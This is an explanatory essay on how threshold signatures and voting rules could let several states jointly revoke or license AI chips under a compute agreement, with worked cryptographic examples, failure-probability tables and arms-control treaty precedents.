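Threshold signing builds on secret sharing, which splits a number into shares so that one share alone is useless. Suppose a dealer wants any two of states A, B and C to be able to recover the secret number 5. The dealer picks a second number at random, say 3, and defines the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. The arithmetic is modulo 17, so the dealer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. State A receives f(1) = 8, B receives f(2) = 11 and C receives f(3) = 14.

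Two points determine a line. The line through A's and B's points rises by 3, from 8 to 11, so one step before A's point it is at 5, which is the secret. A and B can also calculate the secret directly by doubling A's share and subtracting B's (16 − 11 = 5). Other pairs use other multipliers.

A alone learns nothing about the secret. Its share, 8, fits a secret of 5 with a slope of 3, a secret of 0 with a slope of 8, or a secret of 16 with a slope of 9. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely however much computing power A has.

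To require three states instead of two, the dealer adds a random multiple of x², because determining the resulting curve takes three points. Higher thresholds need higher powers of x. Real systems also replace 17 with a far larger prime number, often about 76 digits long.

In threshold signing, each state uses its share of the key on its own equipment and sends out only the result, so nobody ever assembles the full key. Secret sharing alone does not give this protection, because if A and B combined their shares on one computer to sign an order, whoever controlled that computer would have the whole key and could sign every later order alone.

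### Creating the key without a dealer

The dealer in the example knows the secret. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024, RFC 9591) describes how a dealer could set up the keys for its signing method. The dealer must generate good random numbers, keep them confidential and delete them after handing out the shares. Rival governments could not check that the dealer had deleted them.

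Joint key generation removes the dealer. The FROST document leaves the details to other protocols, but a simple version works like this:

1. Each state secretly picks its own line. A picks 1 + 6x, B picks 9 + 4x and C picks 12 + 10x.
2. Each state works out the value of its line at every other state's position and sends it to that state privately. A receives 13 from B and 5 from C.
3. Each state adds the values it received to its own. A's own value is 7, so its share is 7 + 13 + 5 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17.

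The three lines add up to 5 + 3x, so the states hold the same shares as before, but none of them knows that the secret is 5. Each state also publishes disguised versions of the numbers it picked, which anyone can use to calculate the group's public key. Real protocols add checks to catch a state that sends inconsistent values or picks its line after seeing what the others have published.

### Signing an order with FROST

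FROST produces a Schnorr signature, which a single signer would calculate as z = r + c × s. The secret key is s, r is a random number the signer uses only once, and c is a number anyone can compute from the order, the public key and a public version of r. Because the formula uses only addition and multiplication, several signers can each calculate part of z.

Suppose A and B want to sign an order revoking chip 4471's certificate. A coordinator, perhaps a clerk at the agreement's secretariat, passes messages between them in two rounds.

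In the first round, each state generates its random numbers and sends the coordinator a public version of them. In the second, the coordinator sends both states the order and the full set of public versions. Each state checks the order and calculates its part of the signature. If A's random number is 4, B's is 9 and c is 3, the sums are:

- A doubles its share of 8 to get 16, then calculates 4 + 3 × 16 = 52, which is 1 modulo 17.
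- B multiplies its share of 11 by −1 to get 6, then calculates 9 + 3 × 6 = 27, which is 10.
- The coordinator adds 1 and 10 to get 11.

A single signer with the whole key and a random number of 13 (4 + 9) would have calculated 13 + 3 × 5 = 28, which also reduces to 11. In the full protocol, each state uses two random numbers and gives the second a weight that depends on the revocation order and on the public versions of everyone's random numbers. This prevents a forgery attack that worked on earlier designs.

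The states must never reuse their random numbers. Anyone who saw two of A's answers based on the same number could subtract one from the other and work out A's share.

The coordinator learns no secrets, so a dishonest one can delay a signature but not forge it. The coordinator can also check each state's part of the signature separately and identify a state that sent an invalid one. But every state that starts a signing round has to finish it, so one refusal stalls the signature. With a threshold of three out of five, the coordinator can try again with a different group of three. Connolly and colleagues suggest excluding a misbehaving participant from future rounds, which would be a much more serious step against a treaty member than against a faulty server.

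The coordinator also chooses who takes part in signing. Three states could sign a revocation before the other two had heard of it, because the signing scheme doesn't require anyone to tell them. The agreement would need its own rule on notifying members.

Chip 4471 receives the order with a signature. In the most common variants, the signature is 64 bytes, half for R, the public version of r, and half for z. The chip computes c itself and checks whether z × G = R + c × P, where P is the group's public key and G is a fixed public value. Multiplying by G is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. The chip would make the same check for a single signer, so it needs to store only one public key and cannot detect how many states signed. Even Petrie's security blocks, whose circuits have a public key wired in, could use a key that several states share.

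### How many states it takes to revoke or block

A wrongful revocation needs t signatures. To block a revocation, enough holders must refuse that fewer than t are left, which takes n − t + 1 of them. For five holders:

| Threshold | Holders needed to revoke | Holders needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If t of n holders must sign to revoke a credential, n − t + 1 holders can block revocation by refusing. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising t makes wrongful revocation harder and blocking easier by the same amount. (Aarne and Petrie put the number needed to block at n − t, which is one too few. With five states and a threshold of three, if two refuse, the other three can still sign.) Adding holders can raise both numbers. With nine holders and a threshold of five, it takes five to revoke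 and five to block, though a group of nine governments will usually be slower than a group of five. The likelihood of wrongful revocation and of wrongful blocking depends on how the holders behave, which matters when choosing t.

The table covers systems in which holders sign revocations. If chips need operating licences and the holders sign renewals, the number of holders needed to shut chips down swaps with the number needed to keep them running. With a threshold of four out of five, any two holders could shut down a rival's chips by refusing to renew their licences, while it would take four to keep a cheating data centre running. A host state would therefore be more exposed than under a revocation list, where shutting down its chips would take four holders.

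A stolen share works just as well as one held by a government. If signing takes three shares out of five, someone who steals three can sign anything, and someone who destroys three can block every future order.

### One joint signature or several separate ones

States can use a t-of-n rule without new cryptography if each signs with its own key and the chip counts the signatures. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that does this for firmware updates. The chip stores a list of authorised signers and their public keys. When an update arrives, the chip ignores signatures from signers who are not on the list or have already been counted, checks the rest, and accepts the update as soon as it has enough valid ones.

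Separate signatures take up more space than one threshold signature. Three signatures the size of FROST's need 192 bytes instead of 64. The gap is larger for ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. According to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026), one ML-DSA signature takes 2,420, 3,309 or 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level, so three at the middle level take almost 10 kilobytes. The extra data would make little difference to a chip that already has a processor for checking firmware. Separate signatures would matter more in Petrie's design, where every security block would need to store several public keys and count signatures.

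The extra bytes in separate signatures show who signed. If an order with three separate signatures revoked 200,000 of the host state's credentials, the host would know which three governments to confront. A FROST signature doesn't reveal which three signed. The holders could agree to keep a public record of their votes, but three that wanted to stay anonymous could sign without recording theirs, and the chips would still accept the order. Some small states might prefer anonymity, because they could vote against a powerful neighbour without fear of punishment.

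Petrie and Aarne think that proving a state did not sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its private key.

With separate signatures, the chip could also enforce more complicated rules, such as requiring at least one signature from outside the home state's alliance. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within an agreed range. With threshold signing, the states would need a separate key for each threshold, and the chip would need a record of what each key could authorise.

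For rare and serious orders, such as revoking a factory's key, separate signatures seem better because they identify who was responsible and add only a few kilobytes. Threshold signing is more useful where the checking circuit has to be very simple or where existing equipment is built to check a single signature.

### Lost shares and changes of membership

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to void an election because it could not decrypt the votes. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the system required all three parts. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the association's explanation that one trustee had irretrievably lost their part through "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The association held the vote again from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). heise online's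 *WTF* reports that any two of the three parts would be enough the second time.

The same arithmetic applies to signing orders as to the trustees' decryption of votes. If every holder must take part, losing one share makes the key unusable. If signing requires three of five shares, the states could lose two and still sign, but each of the three remaining holders could then veto any order. Losing a third share would make the key unusable, and any chips that depended on it for licences would stop permanently unless they could accept a new key.

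The holders can replace their shares before that happens. In the earlier example, A, B and C could jointly generate a second line that starts at zero, such as 6x, and add its values to their shares. The new shares, 14, 6 and 15, still give 5, so the public key stays the same and the chips need no update. A thief who had stolen A's old share of 8 and later got B's new share of 6 would calculate 2 × 8 − 6 = 10 instead of 5. Related methods can rebuild a lost share, give one to a new member or change the threshold. The FROST document has no section on any of this, so the states would have to agree on a separate protocol.

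A member expelled this way can still help sign orders if enough other members keep their old shares, because the underlying key has not changed and the old shares still work with one another. Suppose the threshold is three, the members expel state E, and two of the others secretly keep their old shares. Those two and E can still sign orders that every chip will accept. The remaining members can promise to delete their old shares, but nobody can prove that they kept no copy.

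The only sure remedy is a new key, which has to reach every chip. With separate signatures, the remaining states would sign an update that removes E's public key from the list, but this too would work only if owners installed it. Threshold signing is therefore more convenient for routine changes, such as replacing a worn-out device, but has no advantage when the members have fallen out.

### Replayed and conflicting orders

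A signature remains valid after the order it authorizes has been carried out. Suppose the holders put 4471's certificate on hold after a suspected theft, then lift the hold a week later when the alarm proves false. Someone who saved the first order could send it again during the next crisis, and all its signatures would still be valid.

Each order therefore needs to name its target and carry a serial number and an expiry date. The chip rejects any order numbered lower than the highest it has accepted, much as rollback protection rejects old firmware. The expiry date is needed because a chip that has been offline since order 11 would otherwise still accept order 12 after other chips have accepted order 13.

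Serial numbers do not help if the holders sign two different orders with the same number. With a threshold of two out of five, A and B could sign an order 12 that revokes 4471's licence while C and D sign an order 12 that extends it. Both would be valid, and the chip would apply whichever arrived first. With a threshold of three, any two groups of signers share at least one member, who can refuse to sign the second order. In general, with a threshold of t out of n holders, the overlap is at least 2t − n. The conflict can still occur if the only shared member is dishonest, but a threshold of four raises the minimum overlap to three, so at least three holders would have to be dishonest.

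### Quantum-resistant threshold signing

A large enough quantum computer could break FROST, just as it could break ordinary Schnorr signatures. Chips may stay in use for years, so the parties to an agreement would probably want a scheme that resists such attacks, but with most of those schemes it is much harder to divide signing among several signers.

*Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini, 2026) explains why ML-DSA signing is hard to divide among several signers. ML-DSA is a lattice-based signature scheme. Its formula resembles Schnorr's, but the results have to be small numbers. The signer discards any result that would reveal something about the key, then tries again. When several states sign together, none of them can see the whole result to test it, and the discarded attempts can leak information. Ordinary secret sharing adds to the difficulty because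 the multipliers it uses to combine shares can be very large, which makes it harder to keep the results small.

One solution avoids large multipliers by splitting the key into many pieces. It creates one piece for every group of holders just big enough to block a signature, and gives that piece to each member of the group. Any t holders together have every piece, while any smaller number lacks at least one. Requiring three of five holders to sign takes 10 pieces, but requiring 11 of 20 would take 184,756, so the method suits only small numbers of holders.

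Other designs hide the key behind extra random noise, which makes the signatures larger. Some also change how the chip checks a signature, so existing chips could not use them. Hash-based signatures, another quantum-resistant family, have no simple formula that the holders could divide, and De Sclavis and colleagues note that these signatures need separate techniques.

Threshold signing for ML-DSA has progressed rapidly this year. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, a paper for USENIX Security 2026, presents the first threshold scheme fully compatible with the standard, for a small number of signers. *Mithril* (Niot 2026) describes the version intended for NIST, which uses the small-pieces method. *Quorus* (De Castro 2026) and *TALUS* (Kao 2026) offer alternatives whose signatures also pass the standard check. Kao observes that earlier compatible schemes had to trade off the number of message rounds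 against the number of signers.

None of these is a standard yet. NIST (2026) is collecting threshold schemes of all kinds and has listed 60 entries over three preview rounds, including FROST, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. When it published the list, it had not confirmed the deadlines for full submissions. Another entry, Kettle, splits keys for HAWK, the scheme that Anthropic's model significantly weakened in July. The new ML-DSA schemes could support a compute agreement with five key holders, but checking separate ML-DSA signatures would be safer until experts have examined the new schemes for longer.

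### A proposal for the internet address registries

The closest precedent for sharing revocation among bodies in different countries is a plan for the RPKI, the certificate system for internet addresses. Five regional registries run it, and each can revoke the certificates it has issued. Cooper and colleagues found many ways for an RPKI authority to misbehave. *Limiting the Power of RPKI Authorities* (Shrishak and Shulman, 2020) proposes that the five registries hold the signing keys jointly, so that if a court ordered the registry in its country to revoke a certificate, that registry could not do it alone.

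Most network operators let their registry keep their keys and sign for them. Under the proposal, the five registries would jointly generate a key for each operator, and each registry would keep one share. New authorisations and lists of revoked certificates would need a joint signature. The registries would also share a single root key. APNIC's *Limiting the power of RPKI authorities* (2020), a summary by Shrishak, adds that the networks relying on these records would check signatures as they do now.

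An operator that wanted a change would send its consent to all five registries through separate software. Each registry's system would compare the proposed change with that consent and stop if they did not match. Registry staff would not need to be involved, which would keep the process quick and prevent some human errors.

Shrishak and Shulman tested four versions on rented servers in Frankfurt, Virginia, Sydney, São Paulo and Mumbai, chosen to resemble the registries' real locations. The fastest produced 3.54 signatures a second. The slowest, which stays secure even if most of the registries cheat, produced 0.95 a second, or about 82,000 a day. The registries needed fewer than 20,000 a day on average, but demand on 1 January 2020 was about ten times higher than usual, and only the faster versions could have handled it.

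Even the slowest version could renew licences every week for the host state's 200,000 chips, which would take about 28,600 signatures a day. Daily licences for all 1,000,000 of the maker's chips would take more than three times as many signatures as the fastest version could produce, though adding servers or covering many chips with one licence would help. The time governments take to decide is likely to be a much bigger obstacle than signing speed.

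Two features of the design would cause problems for chips. All the tested versions stop if a participating registry is unavailable, so one registry could block a signature by disconnecting. Shrishak and Shulman say that other protocols could tolerate absences. The automatic check also works only because the operator agrees to the change. The owner of a chip used in a forbidden training run will not consent to losing the chip's credential, so the key holders would have to examine evidence and decide whether to revoke it. No software in the proposal does this.

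The registries have not adopted the plan. *pqRPKI* (2026) describes each of the five registries as still having its own root. Shrishak and Shulman acknowledged that their solution was purely technical and that legal and policy barriers remained. The registries also rarely collude and are not military rivals, an advantage that states under a compute agreement would lack.

### What a threshold cannot prevent

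A valid signature proves that enough holders signed, but they may have been deceived. The home state could order its chip maker to certify a few nonexistent chips with the factory's intermediate key, then show the certificates to the other holders as proof that someone had stolen the key. The certificates would be real, and nobody outside the maker could easily tell that no theft had occurred. One dishonest state could therefore obtain the three states' signatures needed for a revocation.

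Holders may also sign without checking what they are signing. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message so that they do not approve arbitrary ones. An official who sees only a fingerprint of a long revocation list cannot do this. Each state would need its own software to display the list, and staff who could find out why 200,000 serial numbers were on it.

FROST is secure only while fewer than t holders are corrupt or compromised. If three of the five holders are close allies of the home state, a threshold of three may do little to protect the host state. Sharing one key also does not limit powers that depend on other keys, such as the maker's power to sign firmware that replaces the group's public key.

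The states might also buy their signing devices from the same company. If that company hid a way to copy keys in them, it could collect all five shares and sign alone, even if the states had generated the key jointly and never met. A faulty update could also stop all five devices at once, which would let the supplier block every revocation. At public key ceremonies, like those for the internet's root key, observers can watch people use a device but cannot see what is inside it. Each state could build its own device or buy from a different supplier, but the devices would also need different software and random number generators, because a flaw in a shared component could expose several shares at once.

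## Which voting rule best balances wrongful and blocked revocation?

Threshold signing works with any threshold, so the states still have to choose one. They also have to decide whether every holder has the same number of votes, whether a state may vote on its own chips, and what happens if too few holders sign anything.

Aarne and Petrie analyse several voting rules in an appendix on how states could approve new firmware. They were considering rule changes, but their analysis applies to revocation because a revocation order is also a signed message that takes effect only with enough signatures.

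### Unanimity or a majority

The basic proposal has a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, whose public keys are put into each chip during assembly. All of them must sign every update. If the same rule covered revocation, each approver could block the revocation of its own chips' credentials.

Unanimity makes it hard for one group to use the system for its own political ends, but more approvers take longer to agree, and the holder with the highest standard of proof effectively decides whether to revoke. If four holders accept circumstantial evidence that someone has stolen a factory's key and the fifth requires direct proof, the key stays valid.

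Small states would have no say under this arrangement, so Aarne and Petrie suggest giving them one approver's seat to share. These states would then need their own voting rule to decide when to approve a revocation.

The main alternative is to require k of n votes. Some states could have more votes than others, and even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. The danger is that a coalition uses its votes against one member. For example, it could pass a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one state, to punish that state or make it share its technology. A coalition with the power to revoke could target specific chips without passing a general rule.

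The states could try to prevent this by fixing limits on future rules in advance. The principle that no rule may disadvantage a particular state is hard to express in code, however. A ratchet that only lets the rules become more permissive would be easier to build, but it would also prevent revocation, which always removes a permission.

Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes to block any decision alone, which takes n − k + 1 votes when a decision needs k of n. Suppose A and B have three votes each, C, D and E have one each, and an order needs seven of the nine. Either A or B can then block an order alone, while C, D and E can block one only by acting together.

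A major state might still accept a rule that let others outvote it if it did not know which state would end up in the minority. A government that feared a rival's lead in AI might want the other members to be able to restrain that rival, but the state currently in the lead has less reason to agree.

### An example with five holders

Suppose five states have one vote each and decide independently. If an order is wrongful, each state signs it with probability 0.1, perhaps because of pressure from an ally or a careless official. If an order is justified, each state fails to sign with probability 0.2, perhaps because it doubts the evidence or its ministry is slow. These figures are invented to illustrate how the two risks change with the threshold.

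With a threshold of three, a wrongful order succeeds if three, four or five states sign it. There are ten ways to choose three signers from five, so the probability that exactly three sign is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081. Adding the probabilities for four and five gives 0.0086.

| Signatures needed | Probability that a wrongful order succeeds | Probability that a justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
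| 1 | 0.410 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.0086 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.263 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.672 |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does and how common wrongful and justified orders are. If the two kinds of order are equally common, three signatures are better than two when a wrongful revocation does at least 0.7 times as much harm as a blocked one. Four are better than three only if it does about 25 times as much. Three signatures, a simple majority, are therefore best across a wide range of views about how the two harms compare. If there were ten justified orders for every wrongful one, a wrongful revocation would have to be about 250 times as harmful as a blocked one for four to be better than three.

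The result changes if some of the holders are allies. Suppose A, B and C always vote together, with the same probabilities as a single state. At a threshold of three, this bloc decides every vote, so the five holders do no better than a single holder would. The probability of a wrongful revocation rises from 0.0086 to 0.1, because the bloc can revoke without D or E. The probability of a blocked revocation rises from 0.058 to 0.2, because D and E cannot reach three signatures without the bloc.

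At a threshold of four, the bloc needs D or E to sign as well. The probability of a wrongful revocation is then 0.019, and that of a blocked one is 0.232. At a threshold of two, the probabilities are 0.109 and 0.072. With the bloc, a threshold of three is never the best choice. Two is better if members consider a wrongful revocation less than about 1.8 times as harmful as a blocked one, and otherwise four or five is better. Members should therefore count independent decision-makers rather than countries before setting a threshold. Splitting a state's votes among several representatives would probably not make them independent, since Aarne and Petrie expect governments to make their representatives vote together.

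Giving A and B a veto each also makes both wrongful and blocked revocations more likely than equal votes with a threshold of four would. Under the seven-of-nine rule, with all five states independent again, a wrongful order needs A, B and at least one small state, which has a probability of 0.0027. A justified order fails with probability 0.365. The vetoes may still be necessary to get A and B to join.

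A high threshold also gives little protection against a mistake that all the holders make together. If 2% of wrongful orders came with forged evidence that convinced every holder, the probability of a wrongful revocation at a threshold of four would rise from 0.0005 to about 0.02.

### Expiry and extensions

Under the rules discussed so far, a chip keeps working until enough holders sign a revocation order. If firmware or licences expire, enough holders must also keep signing renewals for the chip to run, so members have to choose a threshold for renewals as well as one for revocations.

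Requiring only some of the approvers to sign an extension of expiring firmware is meant to stop any one of them from refusing to sign until the others meet its demands, which Aarne and Petrie call holding the system hostage. If an extension needs three of five signatures, three approvers would have to withhold theirs to block it.

Some people might want to keep this leverage because a group of states could use it to demand a fairer share of the benefits of AI or a higher standard of safety. But the same threat would work equally well for demands unrelated to AI.

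Hostage-taking is more tempting with individual operating licences than with shared firmware. When shared firmware expires, the hostage-takers' own chips shut down too, unless they have secretly found a way around the restrictions. With individual licences, they could renew their own and withhold their rival's. The states could reduce this temptation by signing one message each week that renews every chip except those revoked by a separate vote. A holder that blocked the message would also stop its own data centres, although a holder with few AI chips would lose little. This method would not work with Petrie's security blocks, because each accepts only a licence made for its own random number.

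A state could also fall back on a baseline ruleset when its firmware expired. It would then have less to fear from losing a majority vote, because it could still use small clusters and approved models. But major states would probably reject a system that could shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

If extensions are easy to sign, a holder might publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones. Revocation has a similar problem. Suppose three of five holders revoke the credentials of 500 forged chips, but one signature is enough to license a chip. A fourth holder can keep licensing them without contradicting anything it has signed. The chips would stop only if their owner delivered the revocation order to them, which the owner has no reason to do.

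As with two conflicting orders, the two thresholds should therefore be high enough that any group of states signing a revocation shares at least one member with any group signing a licence. If there are n states, a revocation needs t signatures and a licence needs e, this overlap is guaranteed when t + e is more than n. If each state signs with its own key, the two messages together prove which states signed both, although the operator of a secret data centre would avoid showing anyone its licence.

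### Reversing the default

States that worry most about wrongful revocation could let a chip run on a licence from any one of them. Aarne and Petrie point out that disabling the chip would then effectively require a consensus. They also describe the opposite arrangement, in which each bloc can disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding a licence. They do not expect states to use that veto regularly. It would mainly give states behind in AI some leverage over those ahead.

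In the five-state example, suppose any holder that would fail to sign a justified revocation would also renew the licence. When revocation is justified, the probability that the chip keeps running is then 0.672, the same as when all five must sign a revocation. The probability of wrongfully disabling the chip is only 0.00001.

But if a ministry is slow to sign a revocation, a guilty owner's chips keep running, whereas slowness in signing a renewal helps to stop them. Suppose half of the 0.2 came from slowness and half from real disagreement. Each holder would then renew a guilty owner's licence with probability 0.1, and the probability that at least one did so would fall to 0.41.

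None of this helps if the offender has a licence key, because it can keep renewing its own licences even if the other four object. If it has no key, a loyal ally with one would protect it just as well by renewing them. The arrangement could still work against a private company that no government wanted to protect. A host state without a key might also like it, since one friend among the five would be enough to prevent a wrongful shutdown.

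If a chip needed two licences instead of one, an offender could no longer protect itself alone. Disabling the chip would then take four refusals, so the offender and one ally could still prevent it. If the chip needed three licences, three refusals would disable it, which is again a simple majority of the members.

### Should a state vote on its own chips?

Recusal keeps a state involved in a dispute out of the vote, but recusing the accused state has no effect if an order still needs three signatures. The accused state would not have signed anyway, so the other four holders must supply all three signatures in either case. If each of them fails to sign with probability 0.2, the order fails with probability 0.181.

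Recusing the accused helps only if the number of required signatures also falls. If two of the remaining four signatures are enough, the probability of blocking a justified revocation drops to 0.027, but the probability of a wrongful revocation is 0.052, about six times what it is when all five vote independently and three must sign.

The accuser may be biased as well. Suppose the home state invents a theft and is certain to sign, while the accused host state is certain to refuse. With a threshold of three, the home state needs two of the other three holders to sign, and the probability of a wrongful revocation is 0.028. The probability is the same if both states are recused and two of the remaining three must sign. If both are recused but the threshold stays at three, all three neutral states must agree, which reduces the probability of a wrongful revocation to 0.001 but means a justified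 order fails with probability 0.488.

Recusal is much more useful with the reversed default, where the accused state's own signature can keep its chips running. If chips ignored licences signed by their host state, the offender could no longer protect itself this way. Revocation would still require all four other states to refuse to sign, and on the original assumption the probability that at least one would renew the licence is 0.59.

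That rule works only if a chip can identify its host state. The maker could record the host in the chip's certificate, but chips are sometimes sold abroad or smuggled. The chip must also be able to check which states signed the licence, which a joint threshold signature does not reveal. The states could instead sign separately, or create a different group key for each possible absence. The second option would require five extra keys to exclude any one state and ten to exclude any pair.

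It may also be unclear which members to exclude from the vote. If a thief steals a factory's intermediate key, several members may have chips from that factory and an interest in the result. If an accusation were enough to remove a voter, a state planning a wrongful revocation could also accuse its victim's closest ally. It would gain much less from this if the number of signatures required stayed the same however many states were recused.

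### What existing agreements do

Two arms-control treaties combine recusal with a fixed threshold but have opposite defaults. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* lets any member state request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member state's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all members of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope.

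The Council has 41 members, so it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection. The state requesting the inspection and the state facing it don't take part in the decision, but both still count towards the total. If both are on the Council, nine of the other 39 members can let the inspection proceed by not objecting.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO, 2023) makes it harder to start an inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve the request within 96 hours. Here too, the two states concerned may speak but not vote, so 20 of the other 49 members can prevent an inspection by withholding their votes. But once an inspection has started, the inspectors have up to 25 days to send a progress report, after which they continue unless a majority of the whole Council votes within 72 hours to stop them.

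Neither rule has much of a track record. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the first two decades of the chemical weapons treaty, which suggests that a procedure that is easy to start on paper may still go unused. In April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

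Both rules also govern inspections rather than revocations. An unjustified inspection may embarrass a government or expose some secrets, whereas an unjustified revocation could stop every imported AI chip in the country. The chemical weapons rule is therefore a better model for a demand to inspect a data centre than for an order to shut it down.

The rules would also work poorly in a group of five. A three-quarters majority would take four votes, but only three holders could vote after two recusals, so nobody could stop an inspection. The test-ban rule would require three of five signatures, so all three neutral holders would have to agree. Recusal works better in a large council, where losing two voters makes little difference.

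The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a closer comparison, because its reversed default restored penalties. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United Nations lifted sanctions. Normally, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto new sanctions. According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, the negotiators wanted a way to restore sanctions that none of the five could block.

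Their solution, known as snapback, is in Resolution 2231, which the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) prints in full. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. After 30 days, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and Britain, France or the United States could veto that decision. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, explained that neither Russia nor China could therefore block the return of sanctions.

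Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on 28 August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief on 19 September, nine voted against and two abstained. The three countries say the sanctions returned on 28 September.

Russia and China did not accept this. With Iran, they argued that the three countries' notice was void because they had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and broken their own commitments. The negotiators had removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions, but not from their enforcement. The committee supervising the sanctions decides by consensus, so either Russia or China can block its work (Sedehi, *UN Sanctions on Iran*, 2026). In September 2026 the two countries also vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor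 the sanctions, despite 11 votes in favour (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

Operating licences would not depend on a committee in this way, because a chip without a valid licence would stop even if Russia and China considered the decision illegal. Enforcement would be stronger, but a disputed revocation would also take full effect before anyone had settled the dispute. A government can ignore sanctions, but the losing side in a revocation could only retaliate or, if it had a key, license the chips itself.

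In the Iranian case, the resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the right to restore sanctions would have expired with it. Britain said it had offered Iran an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with nuclear inspectors, among other steps. When the offer failed, the three countries had to restore sanctions before the deadline or lose the power to do so. An agreement that gave states a temporary power to revoke credentials could put them under the same pressure as that power neared its expiry.

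### Suspending first and confirming later

A single vote has to be quick enough to stop a thief and careful enough to protect an innocent owner. A rule with a quick first vote and a slower second one separates these tasks. For example, any two of the five holders could suspend a credential for 14 days, and the suspension would lapse unless four confirmed it by then.

On the original figures, a justified suspension would have a 0.7% chance of failing to start, and a wrongful order would have a 0.05% chance of becoming permanent. But a wrongful order would still have an 8.1% chance of starting a suspension, and a justified one would have a 26.3% chance of not getting the four signatures it needs to last.

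The second vote should be more accurate than the first, though, because investigators will have had time to gather evidence. If the evidence halved each holder's probability of making either mistake, a justified suspension would fail to get four confirmations with probability 0.081. Requiring only three confirmations would lower that probability further, but three allied holders could then make a wrongful suspension permanent on their own.

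Quick suspension could also save time against a real forger. In the earlier example, the home state noticed the 500 false certificates on day 20, and the chips passed the training limit on day 22. With daily licences, two holders who signed a suspension within a day could stop the last of those chips at about the time they reached the limit. But suspension has to be reversible, so the holders could pause licences or put certificates on hold but could not burn fuses. Suspension would not work against a thief who had the licence-signing key.

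Choosing how long a suspension should last is difficult. Under the test-ban treaty, the Council may take four days to approve an inspection, the inspectors 25 to report, and the Council three more to decide whether they should continue, for a total of 32 days. If chip inspectors worked to that timetable, a 14-day suspension would lapse before they finished. But a 32-day suspension of seven-day licences would leave all the affected chips idle for at least 25 days, even if the accusation turned out to be false.

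Two hostile holders could also abuse the rule by repeatedly suspending the same chips. Suppose they suspend the host state's licences for 14 days, wait one day after the suspension lapses, and sign another. The owners can renew their seven-day licences during the free day, so their chips would work for at most eight days in every 15. The chips would be idle for nearly half the year without a third holder ever agreeing that anything was wrong.

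The members could forbid a second suspension based on the same evidence, but the accusers could easily make a new allegation. A limit enforced by the chips would be more reliable. If each holder signed with its own key, a chip could count signatures and accept only one unconfirmed suspension a year from each holder. Two hostile holders could then impose only one 14-day suspension a year. A third hostile holder could not add another, because it would have no partner still able to sign.

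The limit on suspensions should apply to each holder, not to each pair of holders. If each pair could impose one suspension, three holders could impose three, because they can form three different pairs. Four holders could impose six, but they would have little need to, since four can make a suspension permanent.

Even a single suspension could do great harm at the start of a war, when two weeks without AI might matter more than a year without it in peacetime. Limiting repeat suspensions cannot prevent this. Two holders could also threaten a suspension during trade talks without signing one. Requiring three holders rather than two for a suspension would reduce both dangers, but a justified suspension would then have a 0.058 probability of failing to start.

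Penalties might deter some abuse. If the test-ban Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it may charge the requesting state for the preparations, suspend its right to ask for inspections, or bar it from the Council for a time. A compute agreement could similarly take away the power to suspend credentials from a holder who abuses it. But a suspension may lapse because the evidence was weak or because the offender's allies refused to confirm it, so a failed vote should not by itself count as proof of abuse.

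A cheating state could exploit the annual limit too. It might make a few of its chips look as if someone had copied their keys, wait for two holders to suspend them, and then prove that nothing was wrong. If it did this twice, four of the five holders would have used up their suspensions for the year. The state could then begin its real violation knowing that no two holders could act quickly against it. To guard against this, the chips should accept any order with four signatures, whatever the holders have signed before. The members could also restore a holder's right to suspend after an honest mistake.

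## What should stand between a revocation order and a shutdown?

A voting rule protects a host state only by making signatures harder to collect. Other safeguards work no matter who holds the power to revoke, because the chips or outside observers apply them. Each of these safeguards can also delay a justified revocation.

### Proof of a stolen key

Some revocations need no vote. Suppose the agreement specifies a statement in advance, such as "The device key of chip 4471 is compromised", and genuine firmware never signs statements of that form. If the statement appears with a valid signature from that key, somebody has extracted the key or bypassed the firmware, and the credential is untrustworthy either way. Anyone can check the signature almost instantly, without trusting the person who produced it.

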